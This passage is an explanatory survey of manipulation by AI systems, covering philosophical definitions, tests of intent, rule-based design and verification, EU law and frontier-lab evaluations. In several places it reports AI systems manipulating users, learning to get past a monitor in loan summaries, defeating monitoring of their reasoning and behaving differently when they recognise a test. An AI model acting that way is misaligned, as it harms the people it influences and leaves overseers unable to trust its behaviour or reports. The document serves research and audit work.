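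Susser and colleagues argue against the account with two versions of a story about martinis. In the first, you love martinis but shouldn't drink, and your friends keep putting them in front of you until you give in. Your friends have made you want something you have reason to avoid, but Susser and colleagues deny that this is manipulation, because you knew what was happening and made the choice. In the second, your friends know that you worry about your weight, so they post articles about the calories in alcohol where you will see them, and you decide not to drink. Susser and colleagues say that these friends have manipulated you, even though the decision was better by your own standards.

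The articles are the more useful test for an artificial modeller, because the friends use accurate information and a correct model of what you care about. If you learned of the plan, you might well feel manipulated. But the full definition of hidden influence requires that the friends exploit a weakness in your decision-making, and it's hard to say which one they exploited, since drinking less after reading about calories is reasonable.

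Klenk proposes that manipulators are negligent, in that they choose a method because it works and not because it will reveal reasons to the target. This covers Mark and the politician, as well as a cafeteria manager who puts healthy food at eye level to make pupils choose it. It also implies that manipulation can be unintentional. A PsychSim agent picks whichever message has the highest expected reward, so unless its designer rewards it for informing people, it is negligent in Klenk's sense even when its messages are honest.

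### Incentive, intent, covertness and harm

These philosophers mostly have human manipulators in mind. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) ask what would count as manipulation when nobody designed the system to manipulate. They describe four criteria that a definition might use and the difficulties of each, but do not settle on one definition.

**Incentive.** A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so raises its reward in training. In a causal diagram, this appears as a path that runs through the person:

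```
system's action  →  person's state  →  system's reward
```

A recommender system might earn more by making its users' tastes easier to predict, which gives it an incentive to manipulate them. Such an incentive doesn't always lead to manipulation, since the system may never learn to act on it. Manipulation can also arise without an incentive, as when a language model picks up manipulative phrases by imitating text from the internet. Still, a designer who removes the incentive removes one likely cause of manipulation, however the term is defined.

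**Intent.** Carroll and colleagues say that a system has intent if one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how a behaviour affects some objective. This criterion excludes accidents. A recommender that tries out random choices might once make one that is covert, harmful and profitable, and without the intent criterion that choice would count as manipulation. However, researchers do not agree on how to measure intent.

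**Covertness.** Carroll and colleagues class influence that a person knows about as persuasion if the person agrees to it and coercion if not, so only covert influence counts as manipulation. This division doesn't fit nagging, where the target knows, doesn't agree and is still free to refuse. Covertness is also hard to measure, because asking people whether they noticed a system changing their behaviour may prompt them to say yes. It is also unclear what a person has to know: that a system is operating, how it makes decisions, or how its developers trained it.

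Under one definition, an action harms someone if she would have been better off without it. For a recommender, "without it" could mean a random feed, a competitor's feed or no feed at all, and each comparison may give a different answer. Comparing people with how they were before is no better, because people change anyway and some changes are good for them. Some researchers avoid the problem by treating all intentional influence as manipulation. As Carroll and colleagues point out, this would include even a program that chooses maths exercises to change what a student believes about maths.

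### What an artificial agent intends

Intent matters to most of these accounts, and Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, offer a test for it. An agent intended to cause an outcome with its action if some other action would have been just as good for it, had that other action been guaranteed to cause the outcome too. In symbols, where *a* is the chosen action, *a′* the alternative and *o* the outcome:

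```
value of a   ≤   value of a′ with o guaranteed
```

Alice waters her plants to make them grow. If they were certain to grow anyway, she might as well leave them alone, so she intended the growth. Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire destroys Alice's car. He would have just as much reason to light the fire if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway, so he did not intend to destroy it, even if he knew the fire would do so.

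We can apply the test to Donald, the car dealer who tells a sceptic that a car is unsafe. Suppose Donald knows the sceptic will conclude the opposite, and his only alternative is to decline to answer. Using invented numbers, suppose he values the sale at 10 and the effort of answering at −1. A second version of Donald also values being candid at 2.

| | Answers "unsafe" | Declines | Declines, with the false belief guaranteed |
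|---|---|---|---|
| Wants only the sale | 10 − 1 = 9 | 0 | 10 |
| Also values candour | 10 + 2 − 1 = 11 | 0 | 10 |

The Donald who wants only the sale would prefer to decline to answer if the buyer were going to think the car safe anyway, so he intended the false belief. The candid Donald would still answer, so on this simple test he did not intend it.

Ward and colleagues refine the test because people often act for several reasons. Alice might give to charity to help others, impress her friends and save tax, but she would keep her money if giving brought only one of these benefits. Guaranteeing any single benefit would not make keeping the money as good as giving, so the simple test implies that she intended none of them. The refined test asks for the smallest *set* of outcomes that would make the alternative as good. For the candid Donald, that set contains both the candour and the false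 belief, because declining would be worth 12 if it secured both. The refined test therefore implies that he intended the false belief after all, as one of two things that made answering worthwhile. This seems harsh, since he would have told the truth even with no prospect of a sale, for a value of 2 − 1 = 1.

The test gives a clearer answer about the cautious Donald in Sarkadi and colleagues' simulation. His honest warning misled a sceptical buyer, but he had predicted that the buyer would believe him, so in his model of the world the warning leads to no sale. Ward and colleagues prove that an agent can intend an outcome only if its decision causes that outcome in its own model. This Donald therefore didn't intend the buyer's false belief, though he may have welcomed it.

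*Honesty Is the Best Policy*, a 2023 paper by Ward and colleagues, gives a causal definition of deception based on intention. A deceiver intentionally causes another agent to believe something false that the deceiver does not itself believe. Unlike the definition used by Sarkadi and colleagues, this one also covers a bullshitter, who has no view on whether the claim is true.

An observer usually can't see an agent's values or its model of the world. Ward and colleagues therefore give a behavioural version of the test, in which the observer brings about the outcome and watches whether the agent changes what it does. They demonstrated it on GPT-4 by telling the model to make a user say "banana". GPT-4 hinted at a long yellow fruit, stopped once the user said "banana", and kept hinting when the user said "apple". By this test, GPT-4 intended the user to say "banana" but not "apple".

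Another of their demonstrations shows how the test can mislead. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. Applied literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him. Ward and colleagues suggest that the model may not have recognized what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive, or that naming it made the model put more weight on avoiding harm. A prompt change meant to guarantee an outcome in advance can also alter what a model recognizes or values.

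With a BDI agent, it seems easier to read the intention directly. Bosse and colleagues' prey stores these entries:

```
desire(prey, not(performs(predator, kill(prey))))
desire(prey, observes(predator, prey_runs_fast))
```

The prey's programmed intentions specify what it is trying to do to the predator's mind, and they can be read without an experiment. Ward and colleagues object that BDI frameworks usually treat intention as a basic notion and don't combine easily with statistical learning, which makes them unsuitable for judging systems that learn. This is a good reason not to look for a stored intention inside GPT-4, but an intention that a programmer wrote into an agent can still be read directly.

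The two methods can disagree even about the prey. Suppose an experimenter ensures that the predator already sees the prey as fast. None of Bosse and colleagues' general rules makes the prey drop a satisfied desire, so it would run anyway. The behavioural test would find no intention to influence the predator, although the desire is in the prey's memory. The test assumes that an agent adapts well to changes, which the prey does not. Stored goals can also mislead, for example if a programmer gives the name `inform_buyer` to a routine that picks whatever answer will sell the car. A reviewer can guard against this by changing the stored goal and checking whether the behaviour changes with it.

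Even a reliable test of intent would not be enough to identify manipulation. In another of Ward and colleagues' examples, a recommender can keep a viewer watching by showing him either programmes that match his tastes or addictive ones. By their test, the recommender intends him to watch in both cases, but the cases differ in how it keeps him watching.

### Four cases

The table applies each account to four of the earlier examples, assuming that the bluffing prey is harmless, that the teacher will carry out her threat, and that the deceiver tells the truth because he expects the sceptic to believe the opposite.

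| | Prey really runs fast | Prey bluffs aggression | Teacher truthfully warns the bully | Deceiver tells a sceptic the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence | Disputable | Yes | No | Yes |
| Bypasses reason | No | No | No | No |
| Pressure | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Makes the target fall short of a norm | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Negligent about giving reasons | Yes | Yes | Depends on why she chose the warning | Yes |
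| Incentive | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Intent | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Covertness | Partial | Yes | No | Yes |
| Harm to the target | Doubtful | Yes | Slight | Yes |

In every case the target draws a conclusion from what it sees or hears, so none of the cases bypasses reason in the strict sense. An account that defines manipulation as bypassing reason would therefore miss both the bluff and the false belief about the car, which makes it too narrow to be useful here. Incentive and intent can't separate the cases either, because both are present in every column. They distinguish planned influence from accidents, and all four modellers plan.

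The accounts disagree most about the prey that really runs fast. It changes the predator's behaviour through a true belief, so it is not manipulation on Noggle's account, but Bosse and colleagues say it is. The hidden-influence test is inconclusive. The predator sees the running but not its purpose, much as you saw the articles but not your friends' plan. However, judging an animal's speed by watching it run is hardly a weakness. Whether the predator is harmed depends on what would have happened otherwise. Under the simulation's rules, it would have made the kill if it had believed the prey slow. In a real chase, the same belief would save it a wasted effort.

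The best reason to think this prey isn't being manipulative is that the predator would want to know whether it is fast, and the display accurately indicates that. The prey's selfish motive doesn't make the evidence any worse. Klenk's account counts the prey as manipulative because it did not run in order to give the predator reasons, but in this case that seems to judge the prey's character more than its effect on the predator. The prey manipulates the predator only in the broad sense of steering it, as a gardener manipulates a tomato plant by tying it to a trellis.

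A reviewer who checked only whether the deceiver's words were true would pass him. Under Noggle's account, he counts as manipulative because of the belief he is trying to produce. Carroll and colleagues describe a more familiar example, in which someone who wants to keep you off a plane tells you about recent crashes. The crashes happened, but the speaker wants you to draw a false conclusion about the flight.

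The teacher's warning puts pressure on the bully, but it is open and accurate, it protects someone else, and the bully can still ignore it. On Klenk's account, she is not manipulating the bully if she chose a warning because it gives the bully a genuine reason to stop, but she is if she would just as readily have lied. Her words would be the same in both cases, so only her plan, or a record of the alternatives she considered, would show the difference.

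### Using such models on people

Unlike a predator dealing with its prey, people have a claim to an honest account of others' intentions. The main objections to modelling people in order to influence them concern autonomy, consent and unequal knowledge.

Susser and colleagues object to manipulation on the grounds of autonomy, which they describe as being at least part-author of one's own life. People can usually reflect on what influences them and decide how much it should count. A hidden influence prevents this, so the target acts on someone else's reasons while taking them for her own. *Autonomy and online manipulation* disagrees, arguing that a person can be manipulated and remain fully autonomous, and that experiments are needed to find out whether manipulative technology reduces autonomy. If that is right, a critic of a particular system needs either evidence that it reduces autonomy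 or a different objection. For example, if the system lies, a person can object to being deceived even if she would have made the same choice without the lie.

Consent can address many of these worries, but only for the kind of influence a person has agreed to. People who play Werewolf agree to face a liar, and trainees can agree to practise with characters who hide things. Carroll and colleagues add that someone could ask a recommender to influence them to learn more mathematics. These people consent without knowing each move in advance, because knowing would spoil the exercise. A player who agrees that a character may lie about who the Werewolf is has not agreed that the game may use his loneliness to keep him playing.

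Unequal knowledge makes consent harder to give. Susser and colleagues note that data collectors may hold thousands of details about a person, and that websites and apps can adjust to her as she uses them. They also describe Uber's app telling drivers who tried to stop work that they were, for example, $10 short of earning $330. The target was arbitrary, but people dislike stopping just short of a goal. Unequal knowledge alone can't be the objection, because doctors and teachers also know more than the people they advise. But a doctor has a duty to use that knowledge for the patient, whereas Uber's interest in keeping drivers on the road could conflict with the drivers' own interests.

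People who defend influencing others without their knowledge usually argue that it is done out of care for them. A surgeon, for example, can tell a patient that an operation has a 90% survival rate or a 10% death rate, and some evidence suggests that more patients agree when they hear the first. The surgeon has to say something, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that this doesn't make it harmless to choose the wording that leads to the better decision. A man on a crowded subway train is bound to bump into people, but that doesn't entitle him to bump a rival for a job out of the door on purpose. The surgeon could give both figures, though she would still have to put one of them first. Susser and colleagues allow that the benefits of a manipulative nudge, such as the cafeteria's arrangement of food, may justify it, but they insist that it still does some harm.

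Deception can also be kind. Alistair Isaac and Will Bridewell argued in 2017 that social robots will need to deceive, because many polite or comforting falsehoods help people live together. They hold that people should judge the ethics of a statement by the motive behind it as well as by whether it is true. A care robot might tell a woman with dementia that her late husband is out, because the truth would make her grieve again each time she asked.

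One objection is that the person deceived cannot correct a mistaken judgement about her own good. She might have wanted to talk about her husband's death, but nobody asked her. Another is that a robot's policy applies to everyone it serves. A nurse who tells one patient a comforting lie can respond to that patient, while a manufacturer that permits such lies gives every user a reason to doubt the robot. Isaac and Bridewell's standard also requires someone to find out the motive. A reviewer can at least start from a BDI agent's stored goals, but has to infer a language model's motive from tests like those of Ward and colleagues.

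Benevolent deception is therefore easiest to justify when the person agreed to it while she was still able to, she is the one who benefits, and someone other than the deceiver can review the decision. Relatives and staff could ask the woman early in her illness how she would like them to answer such questions later.

### Whether the model itself is wrong

An agent can model another mind without being open to any of these objections. The teacher needs such a model to protect the victim, and a rescue robot needs one to avoid waiting for a teammate who has not understood the plan. Tact also depends on knowing what would upset someone. Manipulation, however, does not require a model. A liar can say whatever comes to mind, and the language models that learned to exploit vulnerable simulated users were not instructed to model them.

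Mental privacy is a separate matter, because it concerns what a modeller knows, whether or not the modeller uses that knowledge. In 2017 an Australian newspaper, citing a leaked Facebook document, reported that the company could work out from posts and photographs when teenagers felt "worthless" or "insecure". Facebook said it did not use this to target advertisements. Even if that was true, a teenager could reasonably object to the inference itself, as she could to someone reading her diary and telling nobody. The objection is stronger when a model infers states she has never expressed than when it records what she chose to tell it.

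Philosophers and lawyers have begun to treat some of these interests as rights. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites recent work on a right to mental integrity and Cass Sunstein's 2025 proposal for a right against manipulation. A right against manipulation would not by itself stop a company from inferring that a teenager feels worthless, because an intrusive model can reveal what is in someone's mind without changing it, and manipulation requires a change.

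Whether a model is acceptable depends on what it contains, how the modeller obtained it and who can use it. A tutoring program needs to infer which step of a proof a student has misunderstood in order to teach her, and she would expect it to. If it also infers that she is anxious about money, it has learned something it does not need. The program may never act on this, but anyone who later gains access to the model could use it to sell her a loan.

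## Limiting manipulation by design, audit and law

A BDI agent stores its goals as data, so another program can search them before the agent acts. If the agent also stores what its target believes, the search can cover goals about the target's mind. It would expose Donald, the dishonest car dealer, by finding his goal that Ivan believe the car is safe and his own belief that it isn't.

### Rules about what others believe

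A designer could forbid that combination with one rule and insincere messages with another. In Jason's notation, with T for any target and P for any statement:

```
forbidden_goal(believes(T, P))   :-  ¬P
forbidden_message(tell(T, P))    :-  not(P)
```

Under the upper rule, the agent may not try to make anyone believe something it believes is false. Under the lower rule, it may not assert anything it can't find or derive in its belief base. The test `not(P)` blocks both lies and bullshit, whereas `¬P` would block only lies. The agent would check each plan against both rules before committing to it, and discard any plan that broke either.

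Donald can still mislead Ivan by mentioning the passed inspection and not the crash. Neither rule blocks this, because Donald's goal and his statement concern only the inspection, and Ivan supplies the false conclusion himself. A stricter rule would cover whatever the agent predicts its target will conclude:

```
forbidden_action(A)   :-  leads_to(A, believes(T, Q))  &  ¬Q
```

Donald already simulates Ivan's conclusions to choose his answer, so this check would require little extra computation. But it is only as reliable as his model of Ivan. A company could also satisfy it by removing the model of the listener and using whichever message had sold the most cars, which might mislead just as many buyers. And if a listener would misunderstand every available wording, the rule would prevent an honest agent from saying anything.

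Actions can mislead, just as messages can. A prey animal that bluffs aggression sends the predator no message, so the rule about messages does not apply. If the prey in Bosse and colleagues' simulation were bluffing, it would still break the rule about goals, because it stores the desire that the predator believe it is aggressive. A search would find no such desire if a programmer had instead written the instruction "when a predator is near, make a threatening display".

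A plan can also produce a false belief through steps that look harmless. Suppose the second program in the house wants to keep the robot from watering the fern, and knows that the soil is dry. It asks the owner to mist the fern at nine o'clock, and asks the robot to read its moisture sensor a minute later. The surface is wet, so the robot concludes that the soil is damp. A reviewer who saw the two requests separately would find nothing wrong with either. A log that connects them to the belief they are meant to change would reveal the plan:

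```
goal          the robot does not water the fern
depends on    the robot not believing that the soil is dry
own belief    the soil is dry
step 1        ask the owner to mist the fern at 9:00
step 2        ask the robot to read its sensor at 9:01
prediction    the robot will believe that the soil is damp
left out      only the surface is wet
```

All these rules concern false beliefs, so they would still allow an app to tell a driver, truthfully, that she is $10 short of an arbitrary target, or to exploit a well-founded fear. To prevent that, a designer would also need rules about desires and emotions.

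### Proving that a program keeps the rules

Even if Donald kept the rules in a thousand test sales, he might break them in the next one. A model checker is a program that examines every state another program can reach. It either confirms that a property always holds or produces a run in which it fails. As a property, the rule about goals reads:

```
□ ¬( GOAL_a believes(b, p)  ∧  B_a ¬p )
```

Here □ means "at every point in every run". The formula means that a never has the goal of making b believe p while a believes p is false.

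Researchers have checked BDI programs this way for about twenty years. In *Verifying Multi-Agent Programs by Model Checking* (2006), Rafael Bordini, Michael Fisher and colleagues translated a finite version of AgentSpeak into the input languages of existing model checkers. In *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (2016), Louise Dennis and colleagues checked the program that makes an autonomous system's decisions separately from the physical system it controls. Such a proof covers only what the agent chooses given its beliefs, because it cannot guarantee that the agent's sensors are right. Proofs of this kind suit a rule about sincerity, which also depends on what the speaker believes.

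These tools' property languages can express that an agent believes or intends something, but they do not let testers nest one belief operator inside another. In Jason, a tester can work around this limit because `believes(b, p)` is an ordinary entry in a's belief base. The checker can then confirm that a never adopts the forbidden goal, but it does not connect the entry to what b actually believes. If b is also a program, the tester can add the property that b believes p whenever a has stored `believes(b, p)`, but a person has no belief base to compare the entry with.

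Model checkers for logics of knowledge allow nested statements such as "a knows that b knows p". But in those logics, whatever an agent knows is true, so the logics can't describe the false belief that a deceiver wants to create. Nesting also multiplies the cases to check. A target that can believe, disbelieve or have no view on each of ten facts has 59,049 possible combinations of beliefs. Adding what the target thinks the modeller believes about the same facts raises the total to about 3.5 billion.

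### When a language model supplies the reasoning

A model checker cannot work through everything a language model might write, but it can treat the network as a component that may produce any output and still prove that no message goes out until a symbolic program has applied the rules. The weak point is then the translation of each message into a statement P. If the network writes "you won't find a better-loved car" and records this as a claim about the paintwork, the message will pass even if buyers take it to mean that the car is safe.

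Applying the rules also requires knowing what the agent believes, which is hard to establish for a language model. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack the examples needed to test a deception detector because they can't confidently label a model's behaviour as deceptive or honest.

An auditor might ask the model in a separate conversation whether a car is safe, and compare the answer with what it told the buyer. This works only if the model has the same belief in both conversations. When Smith and colleagues instructed Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, they found it very hard to make the model give up that identity. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have the same effect, so they think the first instruction changed the model's belief about itself. Similarly, a car dealer's instructions might state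 that mechanics have checked every car on the lot. A model that then told buyers the cars were safe could be sincere, and the deceiver would be whoever wrote the instructions.

Role-play can make a model look more deceptive than it is. One prompt in MASK, an honesty test that xAI uses in its risk management framework, casts the model as a secret service agent who knows of a security breach. The President asks whether the documents are secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured him that they were, but it also described its own rigid posture and steady voice, as if writing a story. This answer would count as dishonest under MASK, but Smith and colleagues doubt that the model was trying to fool anyone.

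Intentions are no easier to identify. A dog that whines at the door and then plays in the garden may have learned only that whining gets the door opened. Whining even when its owner is plainly sceptical suggests a habit rather than a plan. Smith and colleagues ask the same question about a model that other researchers trained to summarize loan applications. The training rewarded bias towards certain nationalities, while a monitor penalized any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from disfavoured backgrounds more critically. It may have been planning to get past the monitor or have acquired a reflex, which Smith and colleagues think more likely because the training was so narrow. A reflex would harm rejected applicants just as much as a plan, so an audit that looked only for deceptive intentions could miss harm that a comparison of decisions by nationality would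 reveal.

Smith and colleagues accept a model's written reasoning as good evidence when it openly states a plan to deceive, but warn that a model may deceive without writing its plan down, and that more capable models may learn not to write it down. A newer model already shows signs of this. thezvi writes in *Gemini 4 Argon*, a commentary on Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), that the model can often defeat monitoring of its reasoning when it has a motive to, though this hurts its performance on hard tasks.

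A written list of the user's beliefs and goals, like ToM-agent's, may not drive the replies either. To make sure it does, a designer could restrict the input to the network that writes them. One network would write the list, a symbolic program would check it, and a second network would compose the reply from the approved list alone. The first network might still pass on unlisted information about the user through its phrasing, so the entries should use a fixed vocabulary. The conversation would probably feel less natural as a result.

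### What EU law prohibits

Article 5 of the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act avoids the question of whether a system has beliefs. Since February 2025 it has prohibited companies from selling or using AI systems for certain practices, two of which concern manipulation. Article 5(1)(a) applies when all of the following are true:

1. The system uses subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
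2. The objective or effect is to materially distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
3. They take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
4. This causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to them or to others.

Article 5(1)(b) covers systems that exploit a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. It also requires material distortion of behaviour and actual or likely significant harm, but it does not require deception.

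Under the European Commission's non-binding guidelines of February 2025, the ban on "purposefully" manipulative techniques can cover those that a system learned from its data or from human feedback, even if nobody intended it to. This would matter for models like those studied by Williams and colleagues, which learned to exploit vulnerable simulated users without being told to. The guidelines also distinguish manipulation from lawful persuasion.

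A company that breaks either ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €2 billion, the maximum fine is €140 million. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is the lower of the two amounts.

Two invented systems show how the provisions work. A lender's assistant talks to Maria, who is behind on her rent and believes her landlord will evict her on Friday. The assistant can tell from her documents that she has another month, but it doesn't correct her, and it falsely tells her that its loan offer ends tonight. She takes an expensive loan she can't repay. The other system, a tutor, infers that a twelve-year-old thinks a quarter is bigger than a third because four is bigger than three, and asks her which share of a pizza she would rather have.

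| | Loan assistant | Tutor |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulative or deceptive technique | Yes, the false deadline | No |
| Impaired ability to decide | Probably | No, the question helps her reason |
| A decision she would not otherwise have taken | Yes, if she would have waited | Perhaps a different answer, for a good reason |
| Exploits a vulnerability | Probably, her financial situation | No, although she is a child |
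| Significant harm | Likely | No |

Both systems use a first-order theory of mind to find a false belief, but the law treats them differently because of what they do with that belief. If the assistant dropped the false deadline and just offered the loan when Maria seemed most frightened, Article 5(1)(a) would be harder to apply. Article 5(1)(b) might still cover the offer, because exploiting her situation does not require a lie.

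The requirement of significant harm leaves a large gap. If the assistant used the same false deadline to sell Maria a €15 phone case, Article 5 would probably not apply, though consumer law might. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) notes that the Act defines manipulation mainly by its outcomes, and argues that tests should also count "process harm", which is done by undermining someone's reasoning even when the attempt fails. Testers can measure a model's attempts before release, while a regulator may have to wait for someone like Maria to come forward.

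Article 5 also bans systems that infer emotions in schools and workplaces, except for medical or safety reasons. The Commission's guidelines limit this ban to inferences from biometric data, such as a face or voice. The ban would not cover a tutoring system that inferred from a student's typed answers that she was anxious about money.

### A developer's threshold for severe harm

The best-documented company policy on manipulation applies only at a much higher level of harm. In September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) added manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, which sets out how it handles severe risks from its most advanced models. The April 2026 version (Google DeepMind, 2026) still lists manipulation as a misuse risk. A model reaches the "critical capability level" if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes settings, and this could reasonably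 result in additional harm "at severe scale". The company calls this level exploratory and says it may change substantially.

A slightly lower alert threshold is meant to give warning before a model reaches the critical level. If a model reaches that level, the company must add safeguards and write a safety case, an argument that it has made the risk acceptable, before releasing the model outside Google. Google DeepMind also recommends protecting the model against theft by insiders and well-resourced criminal groups. It does not recommend more expensive security, reasoning that manipulation causes harm fairly slowly and that society can defend itself.

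The 2026 version added lower "tracked" levels for harm that is significant but not severe. These cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and the risk of a model undermining human control, but not manipulation. Maria's loan assistant could therefore break EU law while remaining far below the framework's threshold.

When judging whether a release is acceptable, the company may also consider whether competitors already offer an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, on the reasoning that one more such model adds little risk. But if several companies reason this way, each can use the others' models to justify its own.

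### Counting attempts and measuring effects

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) contains the first results for the new threshold. In a study of 610 people in the UK, some chatted with a model about an issue, while the others read flashcards with common arguments. The model had instructions to persuade people and a list of manipulative techniques it could use. Gemini 3 Pro changed beliefs and behaviour more than the flashcards did on most measures, but not significantly more than the older Gemini 2.5 Pro did. The results did not come near the alert threshold.

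The newer model used manipulative language more often than its predecessor, even in simulated conversations where it had only been asked to help the user reach a decision. The increase did not affect the verdict, because Google DeepMind relies mainly on how well a model manipulates people rather than how often it uses such language.

Akbulut and colleagues later tested Gemini 3 Pro on a much larger scale, in nine studies with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. They compared three conditions:

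- **Told to manipulate.** The model had a hidden goal, such as winning support for a policy, and instructions to use specific manipulative techniques.
- **Given only the goal.** The model had the same hidden goal, but no instruction to manipulate. The researchers told it not to deceive people or invent misinformation.
- **Cards.** People read one-sided information on cards and did not talk to a model.

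Participants rated their view from 0 to 100 before and after. They could then act on that view, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus payment. The charities, investment funds and food supplements were fictitious so nobody would come to real harm.

| Topic | Compared with the cards | Effect of telling the model to manipulate |
|---|---|---|
| Public policy | The model changed more beliefs and won more petition signatures in both conditions | No significant difference |
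| Finance | The model changed more beliefs and persuaded more people to invest their bonus in both conditions | More people became surer of their existing view; no other significant difference |
| Health | With only the goal, the model was *less* likely than the cards to strengthen people's existing preference | More people reversed their preference |

In the public-policy conversations, another language model searched each reply for eight manipulative cues, including appeals to guilt or fear, false promises and false urgency. It found at least one cue in 30.3% of replies when the model had been told to manipulate, and in 8.8% when the model had been given the goal without that instruction. Each conversation had at least five exchanges. If cues occurred independently across replies, a five-reply conversation would contain at least one cue 84% of the time with the instruction to manipulate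 and 37% of the time without it.

Yet the model had no detectably greater effect on people's views of public policy when it gave more than three times as many manipulative replies. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that the frequency of attempts does not consistently predict success, so testers need to measure both. Manipulative language may add little to a one-sided argument that is already persuasive. The rate of manipulative cues is therefore weak evidence of whether a model is influencing people.

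The study also can't show how much selective truth misleads people compared with a balanced account, because the information was one-sided in every condition, including the cards. Selective truth is the kind of influence that a model of someone's beliefs makes easiest. The eight cues would not detect it either, since a reply that mentioned the inspection and left out the crash would count as clean if its tone was calm.

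Results from one setting may not apply to another. Participants in India differed significantly from those in the UK and the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. King (2026) reports in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* that the model was least effective on health, and cautions that behaviour in a controlled study does not necessarily predict behaviour outside it. Google DeepMind plans to extend the research to audio, video and models that can act for the user.

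Other developers also assess manipulation. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) treats it as a dangerous capability alongside weapons and cyberattacks. Outside researchers have focused on whether models will attempt persuasion at all. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* describes August 2025 tests in which GPT-4o, Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro almost always agreed to argue for controversial claims and conspiracy theories, but less often for clearly harmful claims. It reports that GPT and Claude have since improved, but Gemini has got worse.

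Gemini 3 Pro is no longer Google's strongest model, and its successors may be harder to test. thezvi notes that Gemini 4 Argon is much more likely to recognize an evaluation, though evidence is mixed on how much this affects the results. A model that behaves better when it recognizes a test could use fewer manipulative cues in a study than with customers.

Google DeepMind also judges its own results. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review of the framework, welcomes its stronger security standard but criticizes its reliance on internal judgement with limited external accountability. Outsiders can at least repeat the human studies, because the company has published the materials needed to run them.
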